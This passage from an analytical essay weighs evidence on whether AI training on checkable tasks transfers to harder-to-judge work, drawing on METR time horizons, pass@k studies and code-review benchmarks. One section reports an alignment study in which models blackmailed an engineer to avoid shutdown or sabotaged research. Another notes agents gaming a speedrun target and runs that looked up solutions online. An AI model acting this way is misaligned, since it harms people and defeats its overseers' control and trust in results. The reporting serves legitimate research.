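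The order of training also matters. Mathematics training after chat training lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2 to 52.2, so training on checkable tasks can undo some of what a model learned from open-ended ones. The reverse order gave the best MATH500 score of any 4-billion-parameter run (83.2) and an Arena-Hard score of 80.3, but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports more encouraging results for mathematics training with reinforcement learning. It compares models of many sizes and families on scientific questions, coding, planning and logic, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning also improved at other tasks, while those trained to imitate written solutions often got worse at them, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In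 the Riverside experiments, imitating mathematics solutions also lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score on the science test GPQA-Diamond, from 43.4 to 10.1.

However, most of the tasks in that comparison have answers that a program can score. Transfer from mathematics to planning a trip within fixed constraints is good evidence that reasoning skill spreads among checkable tasks, but weaker evidence that it spreads to advice or strategy. Even transfer to science is hard to measure with a small test. In *Where and What to Reward?*, reinforcement learning on mathematics left the GPQA-Diamond score unchanged at 43.4, and training on the web questions lowered it to 38.9. The test has 198 questions, and two runs of the same training recipe differed by four points.

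### Whether training creates ability or draws it out

Training on a thousand chat requests with no known answers raised the model's MATH500 score from 71.6 to 76.4, more than half the gain from training on 5,000 competition problems. Requests for things like travel advice are unlikely to have taught the model much mathematics. The training more likely brought out skill the model already had from pretraining.

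Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that RLVR does the same even when the training problems are mathematical. Their evidence is a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are right, the standard estimate for that problem is:

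pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With 2 correct attempts out of 32, for example, pass@1 is 6% and pass@8 is 44%.

Suppose an exam has ten problems, and a pretrained model has a 5% chance of solving each of them on any attempt. After RLVR, it solves six of them 60% of the time and never solves the other four. (The numbers are invented.)

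| Attempts per problem | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 36% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but the original model solves more of the exam with 18 or more attempts. Training made the model more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, code and problems with images. When allowed 128 attempts at each problem, the 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems in the mathematics benchmark Minerva before RLVR than after. As training went on, the success rate on single attempts rose, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

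The researchers checked whether the original models had solved mathematics problems by lucky guesses, since a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning. They read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same for code, where guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes all its tests. By contrast, training a model on the reasoning of a stronger one did extend the range of problems it could solve.

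Other results are less clear. *Where and What to Reward?* tested models with 32 attempts per problem on 90 problems from the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The original 4-billion-parameter model solved 7.7% of the problems with one attempt and 33.3% within 32. After mathematics training with a verifier, it solved 14.3% and 38.9%, so the trained model stayed ahead throughout. But on the 2026 exam alone, the original model solved 11 of the 30 problems within 32 attempts, against nine for the mathematics-trained model and eight for the chat-trained one. That exam came out after the original model, so the model cannot have seen its problems in pretraining. A difference of two or three problems is too small to be conclusive, and 32 attempts may be too few for the original model to catch up.

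Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the training methods of the time and suggest that more training, or practice over many steps in an environment, might do better. Nvidia researchers tried longer training in a 2025 study called ProRL, in which they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks. They reported that it solved some problems that the original model failed however many attempts it made. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, and attributes the gain to the order of the training problems. That is plausible, because a model learns little from problems it nearly always fails.

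The two camps may disagree less than they seem to. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time, so it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model completes the task 36% of the time. On a strict reading of pass@k, the model had the ability all along, since a million attempts would have revealed it, but people using the model would say it had learned to do something new.

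Reliability also matters more where no checker can pick out the one good attempt. One good company strategy among 128 is of little use if no one can tell which it is. If training on checkable tasks also made a model more likely to write its best strategy first, the training would be valuable even if the model never wrote a better strategy than the original model could. But in that case the quality of the best strategy would depend on pretraining, and training on more checkable tasks wouldn't improve it.

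### Transfer of ethical behaviour

Some hard-to-score qualities have carried over surprisingly well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working as an agent reads in company emails that it is about to be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair. The test is whether it blackmails him. Other scenarios give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials, averaged over the three kinds of scenario.

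The researchers first trained the model on invented scenarios much like those in the test, with answers in which the assistant behaved well. They then tried quite different data, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice in an ordinary chat.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
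| Near-copies, with answers that also reason about ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data worked as well as the best near-copies with about 1/28 as much text. On a separate set of automated audits for many kinds of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice had the best overall score, while training on near-copies brought no substantial improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

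The quality of the answers in the advice data mattered a great deal. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution for Claude in view. After training on answers that had not been rewritten, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, almost as high as with no training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that explaining why an action is right teaches more than demonstrating it, and that doing both works best.

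The companies are betting on this sort of transfer, where practice that is easy to provide in one setting improves behaviour in a very different one. But most of these experiments trained models to imitate good answers, without a verifier, although Kutasov and colleagues say that reinforcement learning on the same prompts had similar effects. The training also changed the model's choices more than its abilities. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training answers itself, so it could already explain why blackmail is wrong. If a model can't yet recognise a good company strategy, asking it to rewrite its drafts may not help.

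Some evidence also suggests that training against a test can carry over. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invented training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. The agents optimized for several public safety benchmarks at once. Their best methods also reduced misbehaviour on a benchmark the agents had not used and in audits with long conversations, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents did better than 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Using several benchmarks may have prevented the narrow learning that Kutasov and colleagues saw with near-copies of one test. Chen and colleagues chose these failures because benchmarks for them already existed, and contrast them with alignment problems that people find hard to supervise.

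Anthropic's more recent experience is less encouraging. Jack Lindsey, of its interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice data doesn't contradict this, because it was the most successful of many datasets that Kutasov and colleagues tried, and the obvious first attempt had mostly failed. Strong transfer seems possible, but developers can't count on it and can confirm it only by testing a model on something they didn't train it on. Such tests are far easier to set up for ethical behaviour than for company strategy.

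### Whether hard-to-check skills level off lower

In June 2026 Toby Ord argued against Anthropic that hard-to-check skills follow a different curve from checkable ones and level off lower. If he is right, extrapolating from progress in mathematics and programming would overstate what scaling can achieve in other cognitive work.

The Riverside results seem to show such a plateau. Another team had trained a model called General-Reasoner-4B from the same starting point and with the same checking model, but on 46 times as many checkable web questions. It did no better on open-ended requests than the model trained on 5,000 questions, scoring 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

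But General-Reasoner-4B also scored 77.0 on MATH500, slightly below the model with less training. Its skill at checkable mathematics had stopped growing too, so there was little new skill to carry over. The plateau could come from a small model reaching its limits. It doesn't show what would happen in a model that was still improving at mathematics.

The better argument against Ord is that developers don't have to rely on transfer alone. In *Where and What to Reward?*, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.8 with 1,000 chat prompts to 46.4 with 3,000 and 61.2 with 5,000, with no sign of levelling off. The plateau in the experiment occurred in training with a verifier, and training with a different kind of score went well past it. Companies already mix training on chat prompts with training on checkable tasks, and rubrics give them another source of scores.

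That answers Ord for chat requests, where a reward model has learned what people like from many comparisons. It works less well for strategy or the choice of research problems, because people's first impressions of such work are a poor guide to its quality. The lower plateau therefore remains plausible for work that even experts struggle to judge, but the evidence is against it for work that people can judge by reading it.

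### What would settle the question

The most direct test is still to have experts grade, blind, strategies from copies of one model that were given increasing amounts of training on checkable tasks. The Riverside results suggest that developers should start with a large model that already follows instructions, so that nobody mistakes tidier answers for better judgement. They also suggest training a second set of copies on open-ended work scored by people, to show how much improvement was possible.

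Two more measurements would help explain the result. If the experts' grades stayed flat, developers would need to confirm that the model was still improving on new checkable problems, because the training might have stopped working. Experts could also grade 16 strategies from each copy instead of one. If the average grade rose but the best of the 16 grades did not, the training would have made the model more reliable without extending its abilities, as Yue and colleagues found in mathematics.

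The grading would be affordable. Detecting that experts prefer one copy's work 55% of the time takes about 800 comparisons by the usual statistical standards. At 20 minutes each, that is roughly 270 hours of grading, or about 1,100 hours for the four steps between five levels of training. Most of the cost would be in the training, and only a few companies have both the models and the computing power for it.

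Until somebody runs it, most of the public evidence comes from small open models, and those results may not hold for the largest ones. Each Riverside run took 20 to 27 hours of computing on a single graphics chip, or the equivalent spread over several. Answers during training were limited to about 3,000 tokens, and the models didn't reason at length before answering or work through tasks in many steps. Patel's companies are betting on the ability to keep making progress for weeks despite errors, which such training hardly exercises.

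The result also depends on the model family. The same mathematics training raised the Qwen model's HumanEval score by 24 points and the Llama model's by less than two. The Llama model already followed instructions, which explains part of the gap, but a result that depends so much on the starting model is a poor basis for predictions about other models.

Larger models might transfer skill better, just as they made better use of self-judging in the fiction experiments. The Riverside results show no sign of this so far. On AlpacaEval 2, mathematics training produced 45% of the gain from chat training in the smaller model and 43% in the 8-billion-parameter model. On Arena-Hard, the share fell from 71% to 59%. But a doubling in size is a very small range from which to project a trend to models that may be hundreds of times larger. The largest models could also transfer less in such an experiment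 if earlier training has already drawn out most of the ability they gained in pretraining.

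## Progress on tests that a computer can score

Models' scores on tests that a computer can score have risen fast for years, and have levelled off mainly where models already get nearly everything right. This is the best evidence that scaling still works, but it is weaker evidence about work that a computer can't score, such as a five-year company strategy.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of this progress is the time horizon, which METR, the evaluation organization, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs to do them. Models usually finish the same tasks several times faster.

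Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. One of the harder ones is to write a program that matches incoming payments across time zones and currencies without counting any twice. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of METR's graph, writes in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the task's specification runs to 3,000 words and that experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to complete it.

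METR calculates a model's horizon in four steps:

1. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took three people 2, 4 and 8 hours counts as a 4-hour task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The model attempts each task six times, and a program scores the attempts.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
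4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve has the form:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of 5 hours and k is 0.6. The curve then gives:

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 94% |
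| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 5 hours | 50% |
| 50 hours | 20% |

This invented model's 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. These numbers are close to METR's original results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

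METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks near its 50% horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at a given task length therefore doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of completing each task of that length.

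### The trend since 2019

Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, which multiplied it more than a thousandfold.

In January 2026 METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the new tasks, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old ones. At the new rate the horizon grows about sevenfold in a year, and at the old rate less than fivefold. The change came mostly from the choice of tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

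| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
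| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The first five rows are METR's January estimates. The last is the figure that the journalist Timothy Lee reported in April in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Between January and April, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. An error of that size is small compared with a 200-fold increase in three years.

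In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November and presented results from a wider set of tests. These included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

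The trend is evidence against the prediction that scaling would stall even on checkable work. It is also some evidence of general ability. A person who works on a program for 12 hours makes many decisions that no test measures, such as which bug to look into first or when to abandon an approach. Models that complete such tasks must be making at least some of those decisions well, or recovering when they don't.

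### Exams and proofs

Models have also improved rapidly on exams. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), the best model scored 8%. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with access to tools, which may account for part of the gain.

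FrontierMath consists of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters, predicted that models would score 32% by the end of 2026. He reports in *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026) that models had reached 94% by September.

Formal proofs are the extreme case of a checkable task because they are written in a language, such as Lean, that lets a program check every line. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, the first version of the proof had 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. A program could check the first version even though it was too long for any person to read.

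Proving a famous conjecture requires choosing which intermediate results to aim for, and a proof checker does not score how promising those choices are. The achievement is therefore good evidence that models can learn to make such choices when only the final result is scored.

But bad choices also matter less in mathematics, because a reliable checker lets a system try a very large number of approaches and discard the failures. People had also set the goal in advance, since Riemann had stated his hypothesis exactly more than 160 years earlier. The proof is much weaker evidence that AI can choose worthwhile problems, which is the part of research that O'Neill thinks nobody can specify beforehand.

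### Reliability

Most headline results are based on single attempts or a 50% success rate, but a lot of work has to be done right nearly every time. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls 50% a low bar and objects that METR has no data for 95% or 99%. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. On the invented curve above, the 99% horizon would be about nine seconds.

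METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, which makes the gap between them matter less. If both double every 131 days and the gap is tenfold, a company that needs 80% reliability would get each ability about 14 months after models reach it at 50%. But individual models can depart from this pattern. Although Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, The Decoder notes that its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

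In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google measured models' consistency on 544 questions that people find easy but that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question. Most of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

Random errors alone could cause a drop of that size. A model that is right 97% of the time would get five tries in a row right only 86% of the time. The effect grows with the length of the work. A model that can't correct its mistakes would complete a 100-step project about 5% of the time, even with a 97% chance of success at each step. METR's longer tasks give models a chance to notice and fix errors, and a test suite often helps them do so. But a false assumption in a company strategy may go unnoticed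 for years.

### Tidy tasks

A computer can score a task only if somebody has already decided what counts as success. In the payment task, the specification states which payments match and how to treat each time zone. An engineer at a company might spend weeks getting those rules from colleagues and customers, and the 24 hours cover only the work after that.

The writer Nathan Witkin thinks such differences make METR's graph nearly worthless as a guide to whether AI will replace knowledge workers. As Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out, METR itself lists ways in which its tasks differ from real ones:

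- A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be and how much they depend on value judgements.
- None of the tasks involves cooperating or competing with others.
- Few require a model to make careful use of a limited resource.
- Few punish a single mistake heavily.

Devising and carrying out a company strategy is different in all these respects.

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR gave their longer tasks a "messiness" score from 0 to 16, with one point for each feature that makes real work harder, such as an environment that changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a separate plateau on the messier ones. If that pattern held for all work, messiness would delay progress but not stop it.

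But the tasks cover only the tidier part of the range. None scored above 8 for messiness, while Kwa, West and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A program graded even the messiest tasks, so the comparison can't show what happens without automatic scoring. METR later found that success rates drop substantially when people review the whole result instead of relying on the automatic score.

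Another problem with automatic scoring is that any task a computer can score could also be used for training. METR keeps most of its tasks private, so developers can't train on those exact ones. They can still train on thousands of similar tasks, and according to Wei's verifier's law, training should work best on tasks of this kind. People who expect skill to transfer widely and people who expect progress to stall on everything else would therefore predict much the same rise in scores on these tests, so the rise does little to show which side is right.

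Evidence from other subjects is more useful for telling them apart. METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in several areas outside its main set, but the lengths of those horizons differed widely. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Naam (2026) points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark horizons are also far longer than those OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work.

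Witkin's other main objection is that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR says most of them attended leading universities, and that they probably took longer than people who already knew the project would. If people familiar with the code need only a fifth of the time, a 5-hour horizon becomes a 1-hour horizon when measured by their times. If the error is the same for short and long tasks, it shifts the whole trend without changing its slope.

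*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on 29 November, supports that defence. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts that failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed more. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people could multiply or divide them by 2.3. The reanalysis couldn't rule out that METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time too.

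A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do 12 hours of an employee's work, as Witkin says, but he goes too far in dismissing the graph. It shows large, sustained gains in programming, which is valuable work in itself, and the rate of those gains holds up under most of the corrections people have tried.

### Running out of hard tasks

Lee warned in April 2026 that METR's graph might soon be obsolete because models were completing nearly all of its tasks. The interval for Opus 4.6 was already wide, from 5 to 66 hours. To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and it had few for Opus 4.6.

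A rough calculation shows why so few tasks give such an imprecise estimate of the horizon. If a model passes half of 31 long tasks, its true success rate could easily be anywhere from 32% to 68%. On the invented curve, success falls so gradually with task length that an 18-point error changes the estimated horizon by a factor of 3.5 in either direction. The human times add to the uncertainty because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks and estimated the rest.

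Test makers can write harder tasks, but if the horizon grows tenfold every 14 months, the tasks must get longer at the same rate. Suppose METR pays three experts $100 an hour each to do a task while it times them. A 16-hour task costs $4,800 and a 160-hour one $48,000, plus the cost of paying anyone who gives up. A computer might still score the result in seconds, but finding out how difficult the task is for people becomes slow and expensive.

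Marcus points out that METR's tasks still leave room for improvement if the standard is 80% or 95% success. Using such a standard helps for a while, but it measures how reliably models do day-long tasks, not whether they can do month-long ones.

When models reach the top of a test, their scores stop rising, which can look as if their ability has stopped improving. The best score on FrontierMath can rise by at most six more points, however much better models get at mathematics. On a hard-to-check test, where experts disagree about what deserves full marks, it would be difficult to tell whether scores had levelled off because the models had stopped improving or because the test could no longer measure their improvement.

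### How much better one model is than another

Several analysts have estimated that progress is speeding up, often using a capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used Anthropic's own index. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI similarly finds a clear acceleration on several measures, starting around the release of reasoning models in 2024, but warns that progress on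 work that is harder to verify may not have sped up as much.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, questions whether such comparisons mean much. To say that progress has doubled in speed, we need a scale on which each point represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. Lewis argues that AI has no such scale. A model with a higher score is usually better, but the score doesn't measure how much better.

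Suppose one model improves a test score from 50% to 60%, and another goes from 90% to 95%. The first gained twice as many points, but it reduced its errors by only a fifth, while the second halved them. Both measures are valid, so which improvement was larger depends on whether we count points gained or the share of errors removed. The importance of an improvement also depends on what the test measures. If a model could make scientific breakthroughs on 1% of its attempts, that first 1% would matter far more than any later improvement in the rate.

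Time horizons are an attempt to solve this problem, because an hour of human work means the same thing whichever test it comes from. But the same increase in human time doesn't always make a task harder for a model by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. He found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI, while above that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid growth in horizons between 2 and 30 minutes may have come from the similar difficulty of the tasks, and not from faster progress in the models.

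Lewis's argument is a problem for pessimists as well. They also need a scale to claim that progress on hard-to-check work is slowing, or that models are improving more slowly at strategy than at mathematics, since there is no common unit for comparing a better memo with a better proof. Claims about specific thresholds are safer because they don't require a perfect scale. For example, models can now write a program that would take an expert a day, when three years earlier they struggled with tasks of a few minutes.

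Even a good scale wouldn't show where the trend ends. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, and METR notes that tiny changes in the data so far can produce wildly different ceilings when such a curve is fitted to it. METR has seen no slowdown in the horizon, but that doesn't rule out a future plateau.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

If the lack of a score were the only obstacle to progress, AI agents should excel at tasks that have a precise one. In July 2026, METR tested them on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants can change almost anything about how the model learns. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to METR (2026), four of the recent records are credited to AI agents.

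Each attempt is scored in seconds and takes less than two minutes. The contest also resembles real AI research, and at least one of its inventions, a training algorithm called Muon, is now used well beyond it.

METR (2026) gave six models up to $10,000 each for computing and model use, and up to five days to work. The models started from the 78th record, a training time of about 86 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 reduced it the most, by about 1.5%, or 1.3 seconds, and GPT-5.5 reduced it by about 1%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR ran the training again. Training times vary a little by chance, so the best of many attempts is partly luck, as with the highest-scoring strategy memo in the earlier calculation.

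METR compared the agents with people by calculating an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same improvement. It put the human cost of a 1% improvement at about $2,500, or 16 hours of work, based on interviews with two leading contestants and estimates by a model. At that rate, $10,000 spent on people would bring an improvement of about 4%. Opus 4.8 achieved more than people for the same money up to a budget of about $3,300, and GPT-5.5 did so up to about $2,300. People achieved more with larger budgets.

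These horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work, which is uncertain. If people can achieve a 1% improvement for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. But the size of the agents' improvement doesn't depend on that estimate, and METR considers the improvement small compared with what people have achieved.

The agents mostly ran out of good ideas. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions of the program, largely by adjusting the same few settings. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the two best models' changes worth accepting, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and doubted they would help much with other models. A few changes were better. For example, GPT-5.5 found from its training logs that loading data was slow and rewrote that part of the program. Other changes exploited the target, for example by stopping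 training as soon as the loss reached 3.28.

METR explains the pattern by comparing the problem to picking apples. An agent can reach only the low branches and soon picks all the apples there, so a second run doesn't help because it reaches the same apples. People pick more slowly but can reach higher. One contestant described the human side similarly: "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

A good measure is therefore not enough for rapid progress, as Patel's example of computer use also suggested. This weakens the claim that better ways to score strategy or research would by themselves make models good at them. It also complicates the argument that progress will stall, because models may do poorly at hard-to-check work for reasons other than the lack of a score.

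In METR's runs, the agents used the score only to test their ideas. OpenAI and Anthropic had not disclosed whether they train models on this contest. If they do, the results may overstate what the models can do on an unfamiliar problem. If they don't, training against the same score might teach models to look for bolder changes. The starting point was also unusually difficult, since people had been improving the program for almost two years and agents had already made some of the changes they were best at finding. METR also didn't test people and agents working together. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds that newer models could produce different results, and several have come out since July. If those models still only adjust settings, even with a clear score and plenty of computing time, the shortage of ideas will look more like a lasting weakness of current methods.

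## Tests scored by experts, clients and later events

No program can reliably judge whether a client would pay for a report, so researchers ask people to grade such work. For forecasts and laboratory work, they can also wait and score the model against what happens. If models improve on these tests about as fast as on automatically scored ones, the lack of an automatic score may only delay progress. The clearest comparisons come from studies that score the same work both ways.

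### Code that passes its tests but fails review

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. The projects' developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average and had written tests that the model didn't see. The model's code passed all of those tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that all 15 attempts needed substantial extra work before the projects could use them.

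Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so the result is less bad than it sounds. All four included too few tests of their own, and most had problems with documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person could fix each one in 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original developers had spent. The reviewers also knew that a model had written the code.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger study with stricter controls. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change, and merging it means accepting it.) The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in open-source projects. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes by five AI models without knowing who or what had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

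Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under review than under automatic testing.

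Some rejected changes didn't follow the project's standards, while the rest broke other code or didn't fix the problem. Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were unable to meet the maintainers' standards.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that automatic tests can also reject valid solutions, because developers write them to check one particular change. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found a valid solution for only one.

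### Whether the gap is closing

METR's figures are weak evidence that the gap was widening. The adjusted review score rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, with a standard error of 5.5, so the true difference could be zero. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the review scores rose faster than the automatic ones.

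Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* considers only the merge rates and questions whether they show any improvement. A commenter in an online discussion of the same name replies that the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and that most people noticed a jump in quality with Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Users' impressions are weak evidence of a jump, but the commenter is right that the study doesn't cover those later models.

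Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent coding test in *Introducing FrontierCode*. Their company, Cognition, which sells a coding agent, developed the test with the maintainers of 36 open-source projects. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task turning their standards into criteria. Programs check some criteria, and a language model judges others, such as readability. A code change that fails any essential criterion scores zero.

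In one task, the model has to write a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning that a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning, but sent the rest straight to the error output. The program prints the same text either way, so an ordinary test would pass. But if someone later changes where warnings go, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer counted this as a reason to reject the model's code.

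When FrontierCode launched in June 2026, Opus 4.8 was the best model, with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on the 100 hardest, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*. Cognition had revised the benchmark in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revised version gives a zero to runs that unfairly looked up solutions online. That change would tend to lower scores, so models have probably become better at meeting maintainers' standards, at least where the maintainers can write those standards down.

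### Two pictures of professional work

The two best-known tests of work outside programming give very different impressions. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) uses tasks from occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy, such as preparing a quote for a hospital supplier's client or answering a question about a pension plan. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) uses finished projects bought from freelancers, such as a floor plan with interior designs or an advertising video, and models receive the original brief and files. Both scores are the share of tasks on which judges find the model's work at least as good as a professional's.

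| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
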